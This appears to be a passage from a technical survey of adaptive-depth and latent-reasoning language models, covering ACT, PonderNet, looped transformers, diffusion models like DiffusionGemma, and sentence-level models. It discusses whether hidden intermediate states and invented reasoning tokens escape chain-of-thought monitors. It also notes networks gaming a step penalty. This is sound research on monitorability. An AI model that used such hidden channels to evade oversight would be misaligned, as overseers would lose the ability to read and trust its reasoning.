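Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let such a network take several steps on each item. After each step, a small added unit reads the state and outputs a halting probability. The network moves to the next item once these probabilities add up to at least 0.99.

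Suppose the first three halting probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total goes 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, so the network stops at step three. The weights have to sum to 1, so the last step gets only the remainder, 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The network then carries forward a weighted mix of the three states,

*s* = 0.3 *s*₁ + 0.5 *s*₂ + 0.2 *s*₃,

and mixes its three outputs in the same way.

To discourage extra steps, Graves added a penalty of τ(*N* + *R*) to the training loss, where *N* is the number of steps, *R* is the remainder and τ is the penalty's weight. With three steps and a remainder of 0.2, *N* + *R* is 3.2. Since *N* changes only in whole steps, training can directly reduce only *R*, which it does by raising the earlier halting probabilities. If the first two rise to 0.4 and 0.6, their total reaches 1 at step two, so the model skips the third step and *N* + *R* falls to 2 + 0.6 =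 2.6.

Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to avoid the penalty. They put almost all the halting probability on step one, kept running, and made the numbers in the last state so large that it dominated the weighted average of the states.

The method worked well on artificial tasks. Without it, a small network was wrong almost 40% of the time at determining whether a list of up to 64 values held an odd number of ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With the method and a low enough τ, the error fell below 5%, and the successful networks took more steps for longer lists. When adding numbers, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit. On sorting, the error halved from 12% to 6%, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation. The results depended heavily on τ. The method gave little improvement in predicting the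 next character of Wikipedia text.

### Universal Transformers and PonderNet

*Universal Transformers* (2018), by Dehghani and colleagues, brought the idea to transformers. As Raschka describes the design, the model applies the same block repeatedly, and each position in the text stops separately when its halting probabilities pass a threshold or it reaches a maximum number of loops.

In Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, the same three numbers mean something else. Each is the chance of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. The chance of stopping at step one is 0.3, at step two 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at step three 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, which leaves 0.21 for later steps. In use, the network draws at random whether to stop and answers from the state it has reached, with no mixing. The training loss is

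Σₙ *p*ₙ *L*ₙ + β · KL(*p* ‖ prior),

where *p*ₙ is the chance of stopping at step *n* and *L*ₙ is the error of the prediction at that step. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It pulls the stopping times towards a fixed prior, such as one with an average of five steps, and β sets how hard it pulls. Because the loss scores each step's own prediction, any step where the network is likely to stop has to produce a usable answer.

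Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on a parity task (judging odd or even) with lists of up to 48 values and tested it on lists of 49 to 96. On the longer lists, it was almost always right and increased its average number of steps from about three to five, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance. PonderNet and the Universal Transformer both solved all 20 of the simple question-answering tasks in bAbI, but Banino and colleagues count 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer.

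### Mixture-of-Recursions

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the halting probability with a router, a small trained component that sets whether each token passes through a shared block one, two or three times. The model has separate first and last layers on either side of this block. The researchers tested two ways of routing.

In expert-choice routing, each round selects a fixed share of the tokens. All tokens go through the first round, the two-thirds with the highest scores go through the second, and one-third go through the third. A token that drops out can't return. During training, the router ranks all the tokens in a passage together, so whether a token continues depends partly on later words, which don't exist yet when the model is writing. Bae and colleagues therefore added a loss that pushes the scores of chosen tokens towards 1 and the others towards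 0, so that a fixed cut-off can replace the ranking.

In token-choice routing, the router decides once, at the start, how many rounds a token will get. This needs no knowledge of later words, but too many tokens can end up at the same depth, so training needs an extra penalty to spread them out. Token-choice also scored lower than expert-choice, averaging 40.0% on six benchmarks against 42.6% with equal training compute. A plain transformer with more than twice as many weights scored 42.3%.

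Bae and colleagues then compared expert-choice models with plain transformers at four sizes and three training budgets. The table gives the prediction error on unseen text (lower is better). The recursive models have about a third as many weights as the first column lists, except at 1.7 billion, where they have about two-fifths.

| Size of plain model | Budget 2 × 10¹⁸ operations: plain / recursive | 5 × 10¹⁸: plain / recursive | 16.5 × 10¹⁸: plain / recursive |
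|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 3.09 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 3.02 | 2.84 / 2.95 |
| 360M | 3.38 / 3.10 | 3.01 / 2.92 | 2.78 / 2.79 |
| 730M | 3.72 / 3.33 | 3.08 / 3.01 | 2.70 / 2.74 |
| 1.7B | 5.13 / 4.12 | 3.69 / 3.29 | 2.87 / 2.83 |

The plain transformer performed best at the smallest size with every budget. At larger sizes, the recursive model performed clearly better on the two smaller budgets and about the same as the plain transformer on the largest. Every recursive model with routing also outperformed the version that gave all tokens three rounds.

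The recursive models' saving in weights is more solid than their lead, much of which comes from a shortage of training. Skipping rounds let them read about 1.5 times as much text for the same compute, which matters most when a large model has seen very little. On the smallest budget, the plain 1.7-billion-parameter model saw only 0.6 billion tokens. A developer would choose a model size to suit the budget, and the best models of each kind are more evenly matched. The plain transformer is slightly ahead on the smallest budget (3.09 against 3.10, where lower is better) and the largest (2.70 against 2.74), and the recursive design is ahead in the middle (2.92 against 2.95).

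### When current looped models stop

Huginn stops looping when the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those from the previous loop falls below 0.0005, a rule that needs no trained component. Ouro has a trained gate, like PonderNet's, that gives a probability of stopping after each of its four loops. It exits at the first loop where the cumulative probability passes a threshold set by the user. Other rules stop when the model's top choice is probable enough, when the gap between its top two choices is wide enough, or when the hidden state has nearly stopped changing. Under any of these rules, the maximum loop count still limits how deep the computation for one token can go.

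Several 2026 studies tested whether a trained gate is worth having. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* evaluated models with at most six loops on nested arithmetic with up to ten operations. Some models learned a gate together with their other parameters. Others had no gate and learned from the error at every loop, with a fixed weighting that favoured early loops. After training, the researchers used a simple rule to stop the models without a gate once the gap between the top two answers was wide enough.

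| Training and stopping rule | Average loops for 95% accuracy | Average loops for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same loop count for every problem | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed weights, stop when the gap is wide | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Learned gate, one linear layer | 2.8 | Not reached |
| Learned gate, two-layer network | 3.6 | Not reached |

The gates did badly because the stopping probabilities also weight the training loss. A gate that favours late loops leaves the early ones undertrained, which makes stopping early a bad choice. A gate fitted to a frozen model that had been trained with fixed loss weights worked well, but fitting a new gate to a frozen gate-trained model brought no improvement.

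On the released Ouro models, simple rules and Ouro's gate performed similarly. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared the gate with a small trained predictor on 8,517 multiple-choice questions and found that the winner can depend on how the tester sets the threshold. The gate saved more loops when the threshold only had to keep the measured loss of accuracy within one point, but the predictor saved more when the threshold also had to keep a statistical upper bound on that loss within one point. The predictor had no demonstrable advantage over simply comparing the answers from successive loops, and it lost 3.3 points of accuracy on one benchmark outside its training data.

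### A gate that predicts four loops and runs eight

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models at Apple with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. Their first set of gates, which determine when a token stops looping, learned from a weighted mix of the states from each loop, as in adaptive computation time. These gates predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average. But the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops on average under the usual rule, which stops a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches 90%.

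The discrepancy is partly arithmetic. A token with a predicted average of 3.7 loops can still have an 18% chance of stopping only at the eighth. Its cumulative probability of stopping can't reach 90% before then, so the model runs all eight loops. Stopping sooner made the predictions worse, because training had scored only the mix of states and never the single state that an early exit has to use. Even after all eight loops, reading one state instead of the mix raised the error by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, close to the 0.24 difference between the smallest and largest models in the study.

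Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this, but only with a strong prior towards early stopping. With a weak prior, the gate drifted towards stopping at late loops, and because its probabilities weight each loop's loss, the early loops stayed poor. With the strong prior, tokens ran about three loops, and the models beat otherwise similar ones with a fixed three loops per token by about 0.02 bits per byte.

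A gate that chooses the number of loops for each token had little room to improve on a fixed number. A model trained to run exactly three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight. If stopping early can't beat running every token through all eight loops, a gate that averages three loops can beat the three-loop model by at most that amount. This result covers ordinary text prediction, where extra loops add little. A good gate could help more in a model that gains more from depth, as Huginn does on maths.

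A speed-up can also be a sign that looping has failed. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small models with a loss at each of four loops. The models rescaled the hidden state to a standard length before predicting a token, so the state's original length did not affect the loss. In a 44-million-parameter model, that length reached about 39,000, compared with 44 without the rescaling. Each loop's update then hardly changed the state's direction, and the prediction depended only on direction. The model could therefore stop after one loop and predict almost as well, which made it look fastest in a test of early stopping. But with all four loops, it predicted text worse than the models whose states stayed small.

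### Whether harder tokens get more steps

On artificial problems, harder questions do take more steps. This was true of the networks that Graves and Banino and colleagues trained, and Lam-Muir (2026) found the same pattern in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, which studied a 30-million-parameter looped model that had learned 2,000 invented facts. The model typically ranked the right answer first after one loop for questions that linked one or two facts, and after four loops for questions that linked nine or ten. The answer then nearly always stayed first. Lam-Muir did not test a stopping rule, but one that waits for a stable answer would give more loops to questions that link more facts.

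In ordinary text the pattern is weaker. Graves's Wikipedia network took extra steps at spaces and more at commas and full stops, where it had to predict the next word or clause. It took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict even with more computation. Bae and colleagues show one passage in which "People" and "Drugs" got three rounds and "and" got two, though some other words got only one. Their expert-choice design also fixes the share of tokens at each depth, so a difficult passage gets no more computation in total than an easy one.

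Wu and colleagues tested how much the stopping rule's allocation of loops helps by randomly reassigning its loop counts among the tokens. The error rose from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte, so the rule does give loops to tokens that benefit from them, but the benefit is under 1%. One reason may be that few tokens need more than one loop. Pagadala, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models and found that in most of them, the model's top choice after the first loop was already its final one for the large majority of generated tokens.

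The remaining tokens can matter a lot in a long solution. Pagadala also cites an engineering test in which one setting of Ouro's gate used about 55% of the loops and lost more than seven points on GSM8K.

### Batches and real software

Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and then chooses which loop's output to use, so choosing an earlier loop saves no computation. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* lists speed-ups of 1.24 to 1.58 times for the Ouro gate, but the times are almost exactly the four-loop time multiplied by the fraction of loops used, so they are what a program that stopped early might achieve. On the small arithmetic models, where the researchers measured running time, cutting the average number of loops from 6 to 1.26 made the model only 1.36 times as fast, because the loops were a small part of the total work.

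Servers also generate many texts at once, and a batch has to keep looping until its slowest token stops. In Wu and colleagues' 370-million-parameter model, the average token stopped after 2.8 loops, but a batch of 32 ran for 4.4. This made the model 1.6 times as fast as with eight loops, instead of the 2.3 times it would have reached without the waiting. It was also only slightly more accurate than a model without a gate run for 4.4 loops. In the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, at a threshold that preserved accuracy, single tokens skipped about 10% of the loops, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%.

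Generating one text at a time avoids the wait but leaves gaps in the attention cache, because a token that stopped after two loops has no stored summaries for later tokens to use at loop three. Wu and colleagues' model did worse than the gateless one when these gaps were left empty. Copying each token's last summaries into the gaps, as Huginn does, preserved nearly all of the lead, but the model still did not beat one trained to give every token about three loops.

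Because every loop uses the same weights, a server could instead give a stopped token's place to a token from another text, even if the two are at different loops. Bae and colleagues built a system that does this. Their four-loop model generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as a plain transformer, with slightly worse predictions. It also ran with a larger batch because it needed less memory. The timing excludes storing and updating the attention cache, which is harder to manage when tokens stop at different loops.

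## Experiments with diffusion models and sentence-level models

Looped models still write one token at a time, however much they compute before each one. Diffusion models and sentence-level models change how much a model produces per step. Their developers mostly wanted speed, but both designs also let a model store intermediate results outside the finished text.

### Filling in a masked sentence

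A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in the positions where it is most confident. For a six-word sentence, the draft might develop like this:

| Pass | Draft |
|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | The ▢ train ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | The ▢ train leaves at ▢ |
| 3 | The last train leaves at nine |

Three passes accomplished as much as six. Every position can also attend to every other position, so a word can depend on words that come after it.

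For training, the software takes real text, picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 at random, and masks each token with probability *t*. The model learns to predict the missing tokens. The standard way to score it is the average of

(1/*t*) · Σᵢ −log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the partly masked text),

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by *t* makes up for the smaller number of blanks in lightly masked texts.

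When a model fills in several blanks on the same pass, it can't base one choice on another. If two neighbouring blanks could become "New York" or "Los Angeles", it might write "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per pass reduces such errors but is slower. In the basic design, the model also can't change a word once it has filled it in. A model can revise its draft only if the software masks doubtful words again, or if the draft starts as random words instead of blanks. With random words, no position is marked as finished, so any word can change on any pass.

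### The price of training

Diffusion models need more training than ordinary language models to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated that they need about 16 times as much, which made training them from scratch at large scale look impractical. To check this estimate, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters.

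The masked diffusion model needed 17.8 times the compute of an ordinary model when scored with the formula above, which in effect averages over random orders of filling in the blanks. In practice, these models first fill in the word predicted with the most confidence, and scoring them in that order lowered the multiple to 12.8.

The rest of the reduction came from changes in design. Most large diffusion models now generate text in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. With blocks of 32 tokens, the multiple fell to 9.6, and to 7.8 when separate layers handled the finished text and the draft. Blocks of eight tokens brought it to 4.6, and blocks of four to 3.0. But smaller blocks leave less to do in parallel, and a block of one token would be ordinary token-by-token generation.

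The gap in quality is smaller than these multiples might imply. In the study's fitted curves, doubling an ordinary model's compute lowers its prediction error by only about 4%, so a model that needs 12.8 times the compute to match it has an error about 17% higher when both use the same compute. Closing that gap still takes a lot of compute, and many developers convert a finished word-by-word model instead of starting from scratch.

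### LLaDA, Dream and the commercial models

Two open models made diffusion look competitive in 2025. According to *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026), LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, starts from a fully masked sequence and unmasks the most confident tokens first, while Dream, with 7 billion, took its initial weights from a pretrained word-by-word model. The survey *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI* (2026) lists a score of 65.9% for LLaDA on the MMLU exam questions and rates the model as comparable to Llama 3 8B. Dream scored 77.2% on GSM8K. According to the survey, Dream has a clearer advantage in planning puzzles such as Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, although Dream solved only 16.0% of them. These figures come from separate papers, so they are only a rough guide.

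Google DeepMind's first large attempt at a diffusion language model did better than an ordinary model on code but worse on harder reasoning. *Gemini Diffusion* compares the 2025 model with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an ordinary model that Google DeepMind describes as much larger. The diffusion model scored 30.9% against Flash-Lite's 28.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored 40.4% against 56.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, and 15.0% against 21.0% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

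The main commercial developer of diffusion language models is Inception, a Californian company whose models are called Mercury. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives a speed of 1,107 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis's *Mercury 2.5* records 770, still seven times the median of 109 for models in the same price range. Mercury 2.5 scored 12 on Artificial Analysis's general capability index, just below the median of 13.

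Mercury 3 followed in October 2026 and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs four to eight times as fast, at 1,068 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, quotes the company's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, calling it "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models, but it's way faster". This is a strong result for diffusion as a product, but it is little evidence on whether diffusion helps reasoning, since outsiders don't know how large any of these models are.

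### DiffusionGemma

A fairer test came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma with open weights. It was converted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for any one token. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as training the original, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) by Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma team. Researchers can therefore compare two models with the same layout and origin.

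DiffusionGemma drafts 256 tokens at a time, on what the team calls a canvas. Most diffusion language models begin with blanks, but this one begins with random words, a difference that *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) sets out. Each pass then goes as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and computes a probability for every vocabulary token at every position.
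2. The software samples a candidate for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
3. It keeps the most certain candidates until their combined entropy passes 0.1, and replaces all the others with new random tokens.
4. If the average entropy has fallen below 0.005 and the top choices match those of the previous pass, the canvas is finished. Otherwise the loop continues, up to 48 passes.

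The model takes about 12 passes on a typical canvas, about 9 on GSM8K and about 17 on competitive programming. Harder tasks take more passes, as they do in a good variable-depth model. The model can change any token on the current canvas, but it can't change a finished canvas.

Step 3 discards a lot of information. If the model gives similar probabilities to "nine" and "ten" at some position, the canvas may end up holding a random word there. The model therefore also carries a continuous state from pass to pass, a method called self-conditioning. For each of the 256 positions, the software computes essentially the same mixture of token embeddings that soft thinking feeds back, and a small network processes it before the next pass uses it.

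After supervised training, the team used reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers and trained the model to finish in fewer passes. This raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and the output per pass from 5 tokens to nearly 20. It also nearly halved the length of the answers, whereas reinforcement learning usually makes ordinary models' answers longer.

The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 when both write out their reasoning. The middle column uses DiffusionGemma's weights to write one token at a time, which is still possible after the conversion.

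| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 47.6% | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Tokens per second, one chip | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 running with a small drafting model that guesses the next few tokens, but it is less accurate on every test in the table. The speed advantage depends on the chip being lightly loaded, and ordinary generation catches up at about 32 simultaneous users. In Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend standard Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most.

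The most informative comparison turns off written reasoning. If refining a canvas let the model reason more deeply than the text shows, diffusion should do better than the same weights writing token by token. Across 20 benchmarks, diffusion scored higher only on LiveCodeBench (60.6% against 58.3%), tied on one, and scored lower on the other 18, including AIME (50.8% against 57.5%). The comparison is imperfect because the weights came from a token-by-token model and may still work better in that mode.

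One explanation is that diffusion gives a model fewer rounds of dependent computation for the same amount of text. With written reasoning on, AIME answers averaged 6,445 tokens and took DiffusionGemma about 391 passes each. An ordinary model would run 6,445 passes for a text that long, and each could build on the one before. Having fewer rounds matters much more for a long calculation than for boilerplate.

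Diffusion does help where an early word depends on a later one. Asked to compute 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and put the answer first, Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then had to correct itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but revised it to −15 and then −25 as it filled in the steps below. In Sudoku, too, early entries depend on later ones. After light additional training on puzzles, DiffusionGemma went from solving 0% of grids to 84.4%, although the team didn't give an ordinary model the same training. Mercury 2, which the team also tested, scored 91.7% on AIME 2026, above Gemma 4, so diffusion doesn't prevent strong reasoning. But Mercury 2's size is unknown, so its higher score can't be attributed to diffusion.

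### What could be read inside DiffusionGemma

A finished canvas is ordinary text, but the model discards the drafts that led to it, and the self-conditioning vectors are never text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, examines both the drafts and the vectors.

Engels and colleagues first tested how much information the vectors carry. Each vector is a blend of token embeddings, so one can list the tokens and their weights, a version of a standard tool called the logit lens. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and set the rest to a uniform level. Scores on coding, maths and science benchmarks did not fall. Keeping only the top eight tokens at each position also worked. The information the model uses from one pass to the next seems to fit into a short list of tokens.

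They then checked, on 800 prompts from real chat users, whether each listed token matched the final text at that position or up to ten positions away, either exactly or as a near-synonym in the model's embeddings. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens matched even on the first passes. A random token would seldom match, since at most about 1,070 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary count as matches, though commas and words like "the" would match almost anywhere. So the hidden state consists mostly of guesses at the coming text.

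The top-eight lists were less clear. Late in the process the model is nearly certain of one token, and the other seven are mostly unlikely tokens that matched nothing. Engels and colleagues think these are probably noise but could not rule out that they carry information. The researchers also struggled to make the logit lens work on the layers inside a pass.

How much hidden reasoning DiffusionGemma's design permits depends on whether the states between passes count as readable. Its opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times Gemma 4's if they don't, and 1.1 times if they do. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for calling the states readable is not conclusive, because a token that looks like only a guess could still serve another purpose.

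Knowing what each state contains is easier than knowing how the model used it. The case studies turned up several things that word-by-word models can't do:

- Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model had settled after one pass that the answer would end before position 55. It ended at 50, and at that stage most of the words were still undecided.
- Asked how many squares lie between 400 and 800, answer first, it favoured 9, completed its working, and changed the answer to 8.
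- On an earlier pass over the same question, it held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, and everything after the number shifted by a place.
- Asked to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3, it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it.

The last case is the closest to hidden reasoning. The digit was a necessary intermediate result, like 31 in the box puzzle, but it does not appear in the finished text. It was plainly visible in the drafts. A monitor would need the draft from every pass, which would make its input far longer and require more compute to process. Engels and colleagues looked for a canvas that held two sentences with different meanings at once and found no convincing example.

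They also found that when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number determines the next, it could guess only one number ahead. For that kind of problem, refining a whole canvas does not let the model skip steps that depend on earlier ones.

Finally, the researchers ran a set of published tests in which a monitor reads a model's output and tries to infer something about how the model reached it, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which normally makes monitoring harder. But DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, and a model that finishes one canvas before starting the next reasons between canvases much as an ordinary model does. Nobody has tested monitoring on reasoning that fits within a single canvas. DiffusionGemma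 also never cheated in the one open dataset that checks for outright cheating, so that dataset could not show whether a monitor would catch it.

This transparency comes partly from the design, because the software builds every self-conditioning vector from token embeddings, which keeps it close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different architecture, or heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, could produce states that a list of tokens cannot capture.

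### LaDiR: diffusion over thoughts

LaDiR (Kang et al., 2025) uses diffusion to generate the reasoning but not the answer. An encoder first compresses each written reasoning step into a small block of vectors, and a decoder learns to turn the block back into words. The language model then learns to generate such blocks from the question. It starts with random noise and removes the noise from a whole block over many rounds, and every vector in the block can attend to the others. After completing the blocks, the model writes its answer as ordinary text, token by token.

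Refining a block lets the model revise a thought before committing to it, which isn't possible with a written token or a Coconut-style thought. Different starting noise also leads to different solutions. Kang and colleagues reported that LaDiR was more accurate on maths and planning tasks than word-by-word, diffusion and latent baselines. But the refinement takes time, which is why LaDiR was slower than NF-CoT in the coding tests.

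LaDiR's blocks are also further from text than DiffusionGemma's vectors. LaDiR's decoder can translate the blocks into text, but it learned to write plausible reasoning steps, so a fluent translation doesn't show that the answer depended on the step it describes.

### Predicting a sentence at a time

Meta's Large Concept Model, published in December 2024, abandons tokens as the unit of prediction. It has three parts:

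1. An *encoder* called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors, whatever their language.
2. A *predictor*, the model proper, reads the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the next one.
3. A *decoder* turns the predicted vector into words, in any language it supports.

The predictor works only with vectors, so the words are a translation of its output. Its reasoning therefore counts as neuralese in the categorical sense, though a reader can translate every step into words.

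Many different sentences could come next, so a model trained on squared error tends to predict their average, as happens when predicting a compressed chain of thought. Meta therefore tried diffusion as well as plain regression and a version with a fixed set of codes. It compared these designs at 1.6 billion parameters, then trained one of them at 7 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens. The larger model beat ordinary models of its size at summarising text in many languages, including some it was not trained on. Meta tested it on summarising and on expanding summaries, which require little step-by-step deduction, so the results are not evidence about its reasoning.

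A later design, SONAR-LLM (2025), still predicts sentence vectors, but its training decodes each predicted vector into words and corrects the predictor according to how well those words match the real sentence. This removes the slow diffusion stage and makes it possible again to compute the probability of a text. The largest version had 1.3 billion parameters.

### Packing several tokens into one vector

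*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), by Shao and colleagues at Tencent and Tsinghua University, describes an encoder that packs a fixed number of tokens, such as four, into one vector, and a decoder that recovers more than 99.9% of them correctly. The predictor, called CALM, predicts one vector at a time, so with four tokens per vector it writes a text in a quarter as many steps.

Shao and colleagues deal with the averaging problem through the loss function. Suppose the next vector is a single number that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Under squared error, always predicting 0 costs 1 on average, while predicting −1 or +1 at random costs 2, so training favours the useless middle. CALM uses the energy score instead,

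E|*ẑ* − *z*| − ½ E|*ẑ* − *ẑ*′|,

where *z* is the true value and *ẑ* and *ẑ*′ are two independent draws from the model. Always predicting 0 still costs 1. Guessing at random now costs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second term rewards the model for varying its guesses.

CALM predicted text about as well as strong ordinary models with much less computation. Shao and colleagues tested it on predicting general text but not on long reasoning. At each step, the predictor reads the decoded tokens back in, because feeding in the compact vectors worked worse. Its results therefore return to the first layer only four tokens at a time, so the written text remains a bottleneck.

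### Reasoning in invented tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji and colleagues at IBM, 2026) proposes abstract chain of thought, in which a model still reasons in tokens but not in natural language. The model gets a reserved set of new tokens that initially have no meaning. Given a question, it writes a short sequence of these tokens and then answers in ordinary words.

To make the new tokens useful, the researchers first showed the model its written reasoning with parts masked, so that the tokens had to make up for the missing text. Then they trained it to produce the tokens from the question alone, and alternated between the two stages. Afterward they used reinforcement learning, which works here without the modifications that continuous thoughts need, because the model samples each abstract token.

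The method scored about as well as written reasoning on maths, instruction following and questions that link several facts, while using as little as about a tenth of the reasoning tokens. The frequencies of the new tokens also came to resemble those of words in natural languages, where a few are very common and most are rare. As with Coconut, the savings come from compressing reasoning that the model could already write out, so they do not show that new tokens allow better reasoning.

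Abstract chain of thought is harder for a monitor to read than DiffusionGemma's continuous vectors, which turned out to translate easily into words. Each step is a discrete symbol in the transcript, and a transformer that samples these symbols passes no more information back to its first layer than one that writes English. But the symbols have no agreed meaning, so a reader would have to work out what each one does from the model's behaviour.

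## Comparisons at equal cost

Latent reasoning can be tested in two ways, and passing one test is little evidence about the other. The first test is whether a model can replace its written steps with hidden ones and still get the right answers, which would leave a monitor less to read. The second applies to models that still write out their reasoning but run their layers repeatedly for each token. The repetition adds computation, so it is worthwhile only if an ordinary model could not do as well with the same amount.

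### Replacing written steps with hidden ones

Until 2026, latent reasoning performed about as well as written reasoning only in very small models. CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but fell six points behind on a model with a billion parameters. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that no latent method had matched written reasoning on maths above that size, and that the gap grew with model size. They attribute the gap to Coconut and CODI still producing their thoughts one after another and training them only on indirect targets, whereas each token of a written solution has a known correct value.

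Their own method, LOTUS, puts a grid of blank positions between the question and the answer, with one block of positions for each reasoning step. The model runs all its layers over the whole grid several times, and each run's output becomes part of the input to the next, so every position improves at once. In training, each position learns to predict one token of a worked solution:

loss = answer loss + λ · step loss,

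where the step loss is the average of −log *p*(correct token) over the grid and λ sets its weight.

The step loss scores each position separately. If a problem has two valid solutions, the most likely token at one position may come from one solution and the most likely token at the next position from the other, as when a diffusion model mixes "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". LOTUS can still work when this happens because it never samples the tokens. It answers from the hidden states, and the answer loss favours states that are consistent enough with each other to give the right result.

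On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning's accuracy on GSM8K and was more accurate on average on maths problems unlike its training data. It finished the reasoning phase 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the worked solutions were bare arithmetic. When they were full sentences, it was 6.9 times as fast and about as accurate.

LOTUS is faster because it works in parallel, but it doesn't do less arithmetic. Nearly every token of the worked solution needs its own position, and the model processes the whole grid on each loop. A 60-token solution with six loops would take at least 360 position updates, compared with 60 for writing the solution out.

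Grau García and colleagues tried a similar idea on the coding tests where NF-CoT had done badly. Their design, LLoCoT, refines 64 hidden vectors together over two loops, then writes the program. It averaged 63.6%, just ahead of written reasoning, and started its answer about 36 times sooner. On these problems, though, written reasoning beat training on the answers alone by only half a percentage point, so it was easy to match. Looping also added little. A simpler version of LLoCoT scored 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight. Total throughput rose by only 9.2%, which shows how much timing the reasoning phase alone can exaggerate the speedup.

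So far, latent reasoning has matched written reasoning only on grade-school maths at up to 3 billion parameters and on short programming problems at 1.7 billion. HybridAgent did well at 14 billion, but it wrote much of its reasoning as text. None of these studies tested fully latent reasoning on problems that take thousands of written tokens. LOTUS would need a grid of thousands of positions for such problems, and a handful of loops allows far fewer steps that each depend on the last than thousands of tokens do.

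### What to hold equal

When a looped model still writes out its reasoning, researchers can match it with an ordinary model in several ways. Each leaves something unequal:

| Held equal | What the match hides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | The looped model does more arithmetic and usually needs a larger attention cache | Huginn, Ouro |
| Arithmetic per token | The looped model may store fewer weights, so it has less room for knowledge | Saunshi and colleagues' 12-layer model |
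| Training time | The looped model may do more arithmetic, and the result depends on the chips and software | Loopie |
| Arithmetic, parameters and cache | The looped model may run more slowly, and its layers have a different shape | SMELT |
| Time to the answer | The latent model may do more arithmetic in parallel | LOTUS |

Looped models usually performed worse than unlooped models that used the same amount of arithmetic. Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis estimated in 2026 that running a block of layers *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 different blocks. Running a block twice is worth 1.38 blocks and running it four times is worth 1.89, though they take as much arithmetic as two and four blocks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object in *SMELT* (2026) that the looped model in this comparison also has fewer parameters, which might explain why it does worse.

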